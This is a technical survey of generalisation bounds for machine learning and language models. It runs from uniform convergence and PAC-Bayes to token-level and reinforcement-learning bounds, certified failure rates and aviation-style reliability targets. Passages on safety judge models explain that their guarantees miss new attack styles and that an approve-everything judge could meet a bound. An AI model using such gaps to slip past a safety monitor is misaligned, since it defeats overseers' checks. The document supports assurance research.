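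A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. The signal weight becomes 2√n. The noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The classifier is right when y times its score is positive, and this product has two parts:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
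|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | About 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | About −28 |

A new example's noise vector is nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples, so the noise weights hardly affect its score. The classifier gets only about 1 new example in 25,000 wrong. A training example's own noise vector is part of the weights, which moves its score toward the correct label by the vector's squared length, about 32. If we reverse the signs of its noise coordinates but keep its signal and label, the score moves by the same amount toward the wrong label, so the classifier misclassifies every example in the mirrored sample.

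Under a two-sided uniform bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every classifier in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. To make the bound as small as possible, we can choose a collection of typical samples with total probability at least 1 − δ and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from them. The noise is symmetric around zero, so a mirrored sample is as likely as the original. If δ is at most 1/4, a random sample and its mirror image are therefore both typical at least half the time. In nearly all these cases, the classifier learned from the original sample has a true error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the mirrored sample. The bound must also hold for this classifier on the mirrored sample, so ε must be almost 1.

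We can't avoid this by excluding the mirrored samples, because each classifier has a different one. Uniform convergence allows only one set of excluded samples, with total probability at most δ, for all classifiers. Removing classifiers with high true error doesn't help either, because the argument still works when every remaining classifier has a tiny true error.

The margin bound for linear classifiers fails here too. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training scores are about 36, so the main term 2R/(γ√n) is about 1.9. This term stays at about 1.9 as n grows, as long as D grows with n.

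Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 for the first class and 1.1 for the second. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The moved points have the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the moved point, 0.1 away. Around new points, the boundary usually ran between the spheres.

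Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations around the training data. The large-scale simplicity would explain their low test error, and the fluctuations would make uniform convergence fail. Their evidence is one theorem about linear classifiers, another about an infinitely wide network with an unusual activation function, and the experiment with spheres. Their paper won an award for new directions at NeurIPS 2019, though one reviewer called the claim in its title original but did not think it was correct.

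### Bounds on one side only

On the mirrored sample, a classifier with low true error has high training error, whereas a safety guarantee has to rule out low training error with high true error. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) makes this objection, and the linear example illustrates it. If every classifier in the class has a true error close to zero, then true error can exceed training error by only a small amount on any sample, including the mirrored ones, so a one-sided uniform bound would be very small.

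But this bound is circular, because we must know that the classifiers are good before we can choose the class. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, showed that such a class exists whenever a method's error approaches the lowest achievable error, so a mirrored sample can never rule out one-sided bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their theorem did not cover one-sided bounds. They replied that existing proofs bound both sides in practice. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated for one side only, were nearly vacuous in their examples. Their theorem therefore explains why the known proofs give large bounds, but it doesn't show that a one-sided guarantee is impossible.

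### Replacing the classifier with a simpler one

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, applied uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second classifier that resembles the learned one but is easier to analyse. On average over samples,

gap of learned classifier = (true error of learned − true error of surrogate) + gap of surrogate + (training error of surrogate − training error of learned).

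Uniform convergence bounds the middle term, and the other two need separate arguments. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate that uses only the sign of one coordinate. There are about two million such classifiers, two for each coordinate. The surrogate makes no training errors, so with δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound limits its true error to about 1.8%.

Extending this guarantee to the original classifier requires showing that the noise weights rarely change a prediction. This is a short calculation if the noise is known to be Gaussian, but an engineer doesn't know the distribution. Negrea and colleagues' own surrogates have a similar limitation. For linear regression, they used the function that would have been learned from noiseless labels, which nobody can compute from noisy data. They aimed to divide the explanation of a low error into a part that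 uniform convergence covers and a part that it doesn't.

An engineer who needs a guarantee can instead deploy the simplified surrogate. This doesn't explain why the original classifier works, but that doesn't matter if only the surrogate is in use. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that compressing a network or adding noise to its weights may lead to better bounds because it suppresses the part of the network that is specific to the sample.

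### Comparing only exact fits

Zhou and colleagues studied the kind of linear regression described earlier, with a few useful measurements and very many junk ones. Mirroring the junk measurements makes two-sided bounds fail here too. In the simplest case, there are no useful measurements and the label y is pure noise with variance σ². A linear function that outputs y for a training input outputs −y for its mirror image, although the label is still y. The error is 2y, so the average squared error on the mirrored sample is 4σ². On new data it is about σ², a difference of 3σ².

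Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only functions that fit the actual sample exactly. A function that fits the original sample doesn't fit the mirrored one, so the mirrored sample no longer affects its bound. They proved that, as the sample grows, the worst loss among exact fits with norm at most α times the smallest possible approaches α²σ², where σ² is the noise level. If a training method finds an exact fit with a norm 10% above the minimum, its loss is at most 21% above the noise level in the limit. In this setting, a low norm and an exact fit are enough together, but neither is enough alone. An earlier general bound of this type was larger by a factor of 200,000 log³ n, where n is the sample size.

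Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to finite samples and to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. The constants are still large. They proved that one constant is at most 66. If it is 66, a problem with one useful measurement and an almost unlimited number of junk ones needs about 32,000 examples before the theorem applies at δ = 0.05, and the theorem then limits the loss to about twice the noise level. The proof also relies heavily on Gaussian inputs, and photographs and text are not Gaussian. Uniform convergence can therefore explain how a model that fits noise still predicts well, but researchers have shown this only for linear models with idealised data.

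### What the learned function cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long also proved a negative result that does apply to one-sided bounds. They asked whether a bound that depends only on the learned function, the sample size and δ could certify the minimum-norm fit in linear regression. They compared two kinds of data. In the first, inputs never repeat, and the excess error (the error above the lowest achievable) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In the second, all inputs come from a finite list only a few times longer than the sample, so new inputs often match training inputs. The learned function then returns the noisy training label, and its squared error on inputs that appeared once in training is on average twice the noise level.

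Bartlett and Long adjusted the labels in the first case so that the learned functions have the same distribution in both cases. A bound valid for the second case must therefore be too large for the first, by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The theorem assumes only that the bound doesn't get much worse with more data.

Koehler and colleagues pointed out that Bartlett and Long's result does not contradict their own, because the bounds it rules out cannot use the training error or the noise level. Inspecting the training data could also distinguish the two cases, since only the second contains repeated inputs.

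In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider bounds that can depend on the whole training set as well as the learned function. They call a bound uniformly tight if, for every learning algorithm and every distribution, it is close to the true error with high probability over the sample. A bound can be valid without being uniformly tight.

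They proved that no such bound is uniformly tight when the VC dimension d is at least twice the number of examples. As in the earlier argument about infinite VC dimension, coin tosses label a shattered set of points, here d of them, and the sample contains at most half of the set. Now consider two algorithms:

- One happens to output the true labelling, so its true error is 0.
- The other picks at random among the labellings that fit the sample, so its true error is at least about 1/4.

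Given the sample, the true labelling is equally likely to be any labelling that fits. The two algorithms therefore produce the same combinations of sample and learned function with the same probabilities. A formula that uses only the sample and the learned function gives the same estimate whether the error is 0 or 1/4, so it must often be wrong by at least about 1/8. Gastpar and colleagues showed that such formulas fail in this way for roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution in this setting, unless they already fail for the simple algorithms that output the truth.

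They think this covers VC, margin and spectral-norm bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, though they say other researchers may reasonably disagree. They illustrate the problem for margins with points spread evenly over a sphere and labelled by a hyperplane through its centre. An algorithm that already favours this hyperplane makes no errors, but some training points lie very close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

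### Knowing the algorithm

A bound may also use a description of the algorithm, which can help a great deal. If an algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the same function, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound its error. But for algorithms that learn something, Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off between learning well and knowing when learning has succeeded.

In one of their examples, each input is a list of d digits from 0 to 10, and its label is the remainder when a weighted sum of the digits is divided by 11. The weights are unknown. With n examples, where n is less than d, many sets of weights fit the data, so a learner has to prefer some of them. Suppose it prefers a family described by n unknown numbers. The sample gives n equations for these unknowns, which usually have a solution, so the learner usually fits the sample perfectly whether or not the true weights belong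 to the family. If they do, its true error is usually 0, and if they don't, it is 10/11. Over a suitable mix of cases, no estimate based on the sample and the algorithm comes within about 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

These theorems don't rule out a tight bound for one particular task. They average over many ways of labelling the same inputs, and most of these, unlike the labels of handwritten digits, have no pattern a learner could use. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed a PAC-Bayes bound for MNIST that was better than guessing, although the network had far more parameters than examples. Gastpar and colleagues argue that this bound relied on an unstated assumption about the data and the algorithm, for instance that training finds a solution near the initial weights where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. If this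 assumption fails on another task, the bound will be large but still valid.

A safety case needs a small bound for the network in use, even if the bound is loose for other networks. But the theorems imply that a valid bound will fail to certify some good networks that look the same as bad ones on the training data. A held-out test set can distinguish them. Gastpar and colleagues set this option aside because measuring an error gives little insight into why a network works, but a guarantee does not require that insight.

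They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterised models should state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined the choice of algorithm in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*. They found that some inductive biases make a learning algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds, while algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have them. They define tightness as an average over a fixed family of distributions, so someone still has to choose a family that includes the real task.

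### The debate in 2026

Some theorists still work on worst-case bounds, but limit them to the set of weights that training visits on the actual sample. Mirrored samples are then no obstacle, because weights learned from other samples are not in the set. But these bounds also include a term for how strongly the set depends on the data, and another for the geometry of the training path, such as its fractal dimension. Recent versions replace the first term with an assumption that the algorithm is stable. This is consistent with Gastpar and colleagues' results, but an engineer would have to justify the assumption for the network in question.

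Lawrence Chan is more pessimistic. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* (2026), he gives more credit than before to the theory of very wide networks, which produced a method for transferring training settings from narrow networks to wide ones. But he still considers the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for uniform convergence and the older PAC-Bayes bounds. That judgement is fair for attempts to explain deep learning with weight norms, but it goes too far for guarantees, since one-sided bounds and bounds for simplified networks remain possible.

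Chan was responding partly to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), in which Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose a theory modelled on physics that they call learning mechanics. It would describe how training proceeds and predict overall quantities such as test error, favouring accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly and simple laws relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of data. They hope the theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work, and argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate.

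In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan objects that the theory has had few practical applications so far, and that it is not meant to explain what any particular network has learned or to serve as a rigorous auditing tool. A commenter replies that a theory of data is missing, because a model can generalise only if its training data share some structure with the task. Chan answers that generalisation also depends on the learning method's inductive biases.

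A power law fitted to the test error of the networks Nagarajan and Kolter trained predicts that ten times more data will cut the error to 37% of its value. This is far more informative than a bound that rises almost fivefold, but it is not a guarantee, because no theorem limits how far the next network's error can lie above the fitted curve.

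## Which bounds give useful numbers for billion-parameter models?

A few recent bounds are small even for networks with billions of weights. Their penalty depends on how many bits it takes to describe the trained network, which can be far fewer than its weights occupy in memory.

### Paying by the bit

Suppose that, before seeing any data, we fix a code that gives each function h its own string of C(h) bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin to produce bits one at a time, we spell out the string for h with probability 2^(−C(h)). A run of tosses can match only one function's string, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. We can therefore use them as the weights P(h) in the earlier union bound that divides δ among functions by weights fixed in advance. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes C(h) ln 2, so with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h,

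true error ≤ training error + √( (C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

An ordinary computer file may be the beginning of a longer one, so the code must also include the file's length, which adds about 2 log₂ C bits.

With 500,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a penalty of 0.1 allows a description of about 14,400 bits, which is 1.8 kilobytes or roughly 300 words of plain text. A model with 4 billion 16-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes, so the same penalty would require 2.2 trillion examples. A useful bound needs either a much shorter description of the model or far more examples.

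### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea by letting the learner return a probability distribution Q over functions. For each prediction, the classifier draws a function at random from Q. The weights P are still fixed in advance, and the penalty now depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. David McAllester proved the original theorem in 1999. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a later version:

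kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Both errors are averages over Q, and kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart the error rates q and p are.

If Q puts all its weight on one function, KL(Q‖P) equals C(h) ln 2, the same penalty as before. If Q is spread evenly over 2^100 functions that each take C bits to describe, the penalty falls to C − 100 bits, because we no longer have to specify which of them we mean. A network that tolerates noise in its weights therefore has a smaller penalty, as in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. The version above is also tighter at low training error. For a 14,400-bit function that makes no errors on 500,000 training examples, it limits the true error to 2%, compared with 10% under the square-root formula.

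Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to get the first non-vacuous bounds for modern overparameterised networks. They trained networks with up to millions of weights on a two-class version of the MNIST digits. They then placed a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and adjusted its centre and its spread in each direction to make the bound as small as possible. The resulting bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%, which is far better than guessing but five to seven times the limit of about 3% obtained from held-out images. The bounds apply to a network that adds fresh noise to its weights for every prediction, whereas people normally keep the weights fixed.

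### Documents and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) mixed a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps every probability above a fixed minimum, so the loss has an upper limit. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to 849 million parameters.

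Some bounds for language models count each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so models had to be extremely compressible to get useful bounds. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that these models wrote ungrammatical text.

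This second paper counts tokens instead. At each position in the training text, it subtracts the model's expected loss given the preceding text from the loss on the actual next token. This difference is zero on average, whatever the preceding text. By Azuma's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's, the average of many such differences is close to zero even though the tokens are not independent. The bound can therefore use the number of tokens, which may be a trillion, as its sample size.

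That is enough data to cover well-known models whose developers never intended them to be compressible. Lotfi and colleagues took versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to about 2 bits each and evaluated them on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound on share of next tokens predicted wrongly | Part due to description length, at 2 bits per weight | Bound on loss, bits per token |
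|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | About 6 points | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | About 9 points | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | About 20 points | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | None | 14.97 |

Subtracting the penalty suggests that all three models mispredicted roughly 40% of tokens. The largest model has the worst bound because its description is ten times longer than the smallest model's, while its predictions are only slightly better.

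These bounds limit only the average loss on next tokens drawn afresh after contexts from the training set. They don't cover new contexts, and a user's prompt is usually new. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most texts have many plausible continuations, so a model can't do well on fresh tokens by memorising the old ones. They also found that an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracked the accuracy of GPT-2 models on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that the quantity is meaningful, but the link between performance on old contexts and on new ones has only been observed in a few models.

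Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. They studied the Pythia family of models at the point where each had seen about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Let κ be the model's description length in bits, times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. Let V be the number of possible tokens and Σ a measure of how much the loss varies from token to token. Apart from the loss added by rounding the weights, their bound on the gap is

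κ ln V + Σ√κ + √(2κ).

With 3 bits per weight, κ is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues estimate the three terms at about 1.2, 0.03 and 0.5 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and rounding adds 0.1. The total gap is about 1.8 nats, on top of a measured loss of about 2. The model typically gives the right token a 1 in 7 chance, and the bound guarantees about 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 50,000 for random guessing.

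The ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every model size, so κ stays constant if the number of bits per weight does. The loss variation and the rounding error both shrink as models grow, so larger models have better bounds here.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) reduced κ as well, by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a stronger teacher picks among them so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. The description records only the picks. Anyone who also has the student's initial weights and the random seed can replay the training and recover the student exactly. Each pick takes few bits to record when the student and teacher nearly agree, so the description's length depends on how much the student had to learn rather than on its size.

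For compute-optimal models this comes to about 1 bit per weight, and the figure falls as models grow. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 4 bits to 1 bit reduces κ ln V + √(2κ) from about 2.0 nats to 0.6. Qiu and colleagues' bounds for billion-parameter models were tighter than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding didn't make the model any worse. They calculated the length of the description without producing it, because writing out the picks could take impractically long. The bound applies to the student, not the teacher.

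### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Predicting the next token well is only indirectly related to giving right answers. In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the share of right answers itself. In this kind of training, a model writes answers to questions, a program checks them, and the training makes answers that pass more likely. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it in three stages:

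1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning. It used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small, low-rank correction to the weight matrices.
2. They trained a student, starting from the same base model, to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. It could adjust only 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in all.
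3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

The changes to the base model then took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to encode, at most about one kilobyte. The bound depends only on the final student, so a teacher of any size can help find that student without loosening the bound.

Language models choose their tokens at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues draw the random numbers first, in a way that doesn't depend on the model. At each step the model adds one random number to the score of each token and picks the highest total. With suitable random numbers, known as Gumbel noise, this gives exactly the usual probabilities. Each student is now a fixed function of the question and the noise, and the description-length argument applies. With n training questions and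 k answers to each, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every student,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

They measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training questions, with 64 answers to each. Using a subset costs about 2 more percentage points. Putting their figures into the formula with δ = 0.05 gives these penalties:

| Domain | Training questions | Description of the change, bits | Total penalty, percentage points |
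|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with the paper's summary that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. They are also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the student must have learned something in training that carries over to new questions from the same source. The largest gain is in text-to-SQL, which means turning a plain-language question into a database query. The base model got about 5% of the queries right, and the bound for the student is about 56%. Some of that gain may come from learning the strict answer format, since the checker rejects correct queries that lack the required tags.

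Each stage of the pipeline matters. Training the 3,984 numbers directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15 points on average. An ordinary LoRA student on the same base model had a vacuous bound at every level of weight rounding tried.

The theorem assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from one distribution and that future questions come from the same distribution. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail under a change of domain unless labelled examples from the new domain are available. They exclude live tools whose behaviour changes over time. They add that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that such models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

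Independence is doubtful in at least one of the four domains. The 2.5 million text-to-SQL questions cover only 16,583 databases, or about 150 questions per database. For someone who wants to use the model on a new database, the number of databases is the more relevant sample size. With n = 16,583, the same formula gives a penalty of about 48 points instead of 6.

### Models that judge safety

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied the method to a safety task in November 2026. A judge here is a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response and decides whether the response is safe. They fine-tuned five existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. In their most compact setting, the change to an 8-billion-parameter judge consists of 32 numbers of 2 bits each and one 16-bit scale,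 or 80 bits before some small additions. The ranges below cover the five judges, each in the compact version with the tightest bound:

| Dataset | Training examples | Measured test error | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

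The bounds are within two percentage points of the measured error with 300,000 examples, but with 792 examples, even a description of about a hundred bits adds some 20 points to the bound.

Judges fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA usually made fewer mistakes than the compact judges, but their bounds were vacuous on every dataset. On BeaverTails, their test error was about 14%, 2 to 7 points lower than the compact judges' error. A developer who wants this kind of guarantee may therefore have to deploy a less accurate judge.

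### How the charge differs from VC and margin bounds

VC, margin and description-length bounds all divide δ among the functions that training might return, or among groups of similar functions, but their penalties for complexity differ. The VC bound applies the same penalty to every function in a class, while in a description-length bound the penalty depends on the length of each function's description.

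Margin bounds are related to description-length bounds. In Grønlund and colleagues' proof, a wide margin helps because a classifier with a wide margin has a short description. The spectral-norm bounds for deep networks also account for small changes to the weights, but they assume the worst case at every layer. The newer methods instead round the actual network's weights and measure the rounded network's error.

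Zhu and colleagues' student model has so little freedom that the ordinary finite-class bound would also have given useful numbers. It has 3,984 adjustable numbers, each with five possible values. If we gave every setting of these numbers equal weight, and added 80 bits to specify the five values, each description would take 9,331 bits. The basic penalty, before the corrections for sampling, would rise from 7.7 to 8.4 points for mathematics and from 4.9 to 8.0 for programming. These differences show how much of the improvement comes from basing the penalty on each model's own description length, rather than from the small class. The VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits, so it is at most 9,331. With that figure, Vapnik's formula allows a gap of 34 points for mathematics.

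### What the guarantees cover

All of these guarantees apply to a modified model, which was a network with noisy weights for Dziugaite and Roy and a rounded or distilled version for the language models. In three of Zhu and colleagues' four domains, distillation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and the more accurate teacher has no guarantee. If the compressed model performs well enough, a developer can deploy it instead, so that the guarantee covers the deployed model.

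These bounds guarantee an average. A text-to-SQL accuracy of at least 56% allows errors in up to 44% of queries, and the bound doesn't limit how harmful those errors are. For the judges, approving a dangerous response counts the same as blocking a harmless one. A judge that approved every response would satisfy the best BeaverTails bound if fewer than 16.9% of responses were unsafe.

The average also applies to only one source of data. For a judge, that source includes the model that writes the responses, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the users' prompts. Lamb and colleagues say that changing any of these requires a new calculation on labelled examples. The source may contain attacks, as with Egida, which consists entirely of attempts to bypass safety training. The bound then covers further attacks from the same distribution, but not a new style of attack.

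The theorem takes the base model as given, so the complexity penalty for a fine-tuned model covers only the change made in fine-tuning. One kilobyte is enough to describe Zhu and colleagues' student model, but only to someone who already has the 8-gigabyte base model. The accuracy guarantee still applies to the whole fine-tuned model, but a short description of the change doesn't explain why the base model generalises.

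A bound can leave the base model out of its complexity penalty only if the model's weights do not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. This condition is easy to violate. Zhu and colleagues took their mathematics questions from a collection published in 2024, and their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, appeared in 2026, so its pretraining data may include many of the questions. If so, the proof does not apply, and the measured accuracy could be too high for reasons the penalty doesn't cover. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were in the judges' original training data, but an auditor would want stronger evidence.

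A developer could also get a bound without compression by setting some labelled examples aside and testing the finished model on them. Lamb and colleagues compared this held-out bound with the description-length bound. On the two small datasets, the held-out bound became tighter when they set aside about 10% of the data, and on Aegis 1% was enough. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other. The description-length bound is therefore most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to spare any for testing, but both bounds are loose in that situation.

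## How rare a failure can be certified from test data, and what do aviation regulators ask for?

A model tested on held-out data is a single classifier fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error regardless of the model's size. For a model that almost never fails, an exact calculation gives a much tighter bound.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on k of n independent test examples. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is

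(1 − p)^n + C(n, 1) p(1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n, k) p^k(1 − p)^(n−k).

This probability falls as p rises. The Clopper-Pearson limit, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, is the value of p at which the probability equals δ. A model with a higher failure rate would do at least this well on the test with probability below δ, so the true rate is at most the limit with confidence 1 − δ.

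If the model never fails in the test, only the first term remains, and solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives p ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three: n independent tests without a failure certify a failure rate of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests the two methods compare like this:

| Failures in 10,000 tests | Exact limit on the failure rate | Limit from Hoeffding's inequality |
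|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| 300 | 0.033 | 0.042 |

Even for a perfect model, n tests cannot certify a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion. A model that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing such a test, and a model ten times better than required still fails it about a quarter of the time. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the limit only to 6.9/n.

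### Using the same test set again

The limit holds for a model chosen without using the test set. If a developer tests 100 finished models on the same examples and deploys the best one, the union bound replaces δ with δ/100. Zero failures on 10,000 examples then certify a failure rate of at most 0.00076 instead of 0.0003.

Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee more when each result influences the next model. Suppose a developer builds and tests 100 models in turn on the same 10,000 examples. Each possible sequence of earlier results could have led to a different later model, and the union bound has to cover all of these models. If the developer learns only whether each model passed, there are about 2^100 possibilities, and the gap that Hoeffding's inequality allows rises from 0.012 to 0.060. If the developer sees the exact number of errors each time, the gap rises to 0.21.

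These are worst cases. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could submit repeatedly against one test set while the organisers kept a second set hidden. Scores on the two sets were usually close, so reusing the first set had done little harm. A certification test still has to allow for the worst case, because an applicant has an incentive to keep trying models until one passes.

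### One failure in a billion flight hours

For large aeroplanes, European and American regulators expect a failure that would cause a catastrophe to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They accept higher rates for less severe failures. The rule of three turns these targets into test times:

| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
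|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Even 10,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for 34 years without a single such failure to meet the last target.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined the shortcut of running several independently written versions of a program and relying on them not to fail together. If two versions each fail independently once in 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one version's failures come from situations that also make the other fail, both fail together about once in three million hours. Distinguishing these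 cases by testing requires observing joint failures, which takes about as long as testing the whole system directly.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If every failure rate is equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A year of testing without a failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of a second year without one. Anyone who is confident in a rate of one failure in a billion hours after a feasible test must have been nearly as confident before it. A careful development process or a good record with similar products can justify some prior confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify that much.

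### Extrapolating beyond the test

Two recent methods estimate the rates of language-model behaviours that are too rare to observe in an ordinary test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input makes a small transformer output a particular next token. They measured true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by running the model on about four billion inputs. They allowed their estimators only about 65,000 runs of the model, usually too few for the token to appear even once.

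The more successful estimators used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that favours the rare output, then corrects for the alteration. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the altered distribution, its result counts for one thousandth. Other estimators fit a simple distribution to the model's internal activations and calculate how much of its tail would produce the output. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but neither gives a confidence limit like Clopper and Pearson's. If importance sampling never finds the inputs that cause a failure, its estimate will be too low, with no warning. Importance sampling also needs a precise mathematical description of the input distribution, which nobody has for real users' requests.

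*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolated from the worst queries in a test. For each query, the researchers estimated the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. This probability can be measured even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

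Suppose the worst of 10 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10^(−9), the worst of 100 with probability 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^(−4). Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. If this continues, the worst of a million queries will produce the behaviour about 6.5% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have revealed it. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had evaluated.

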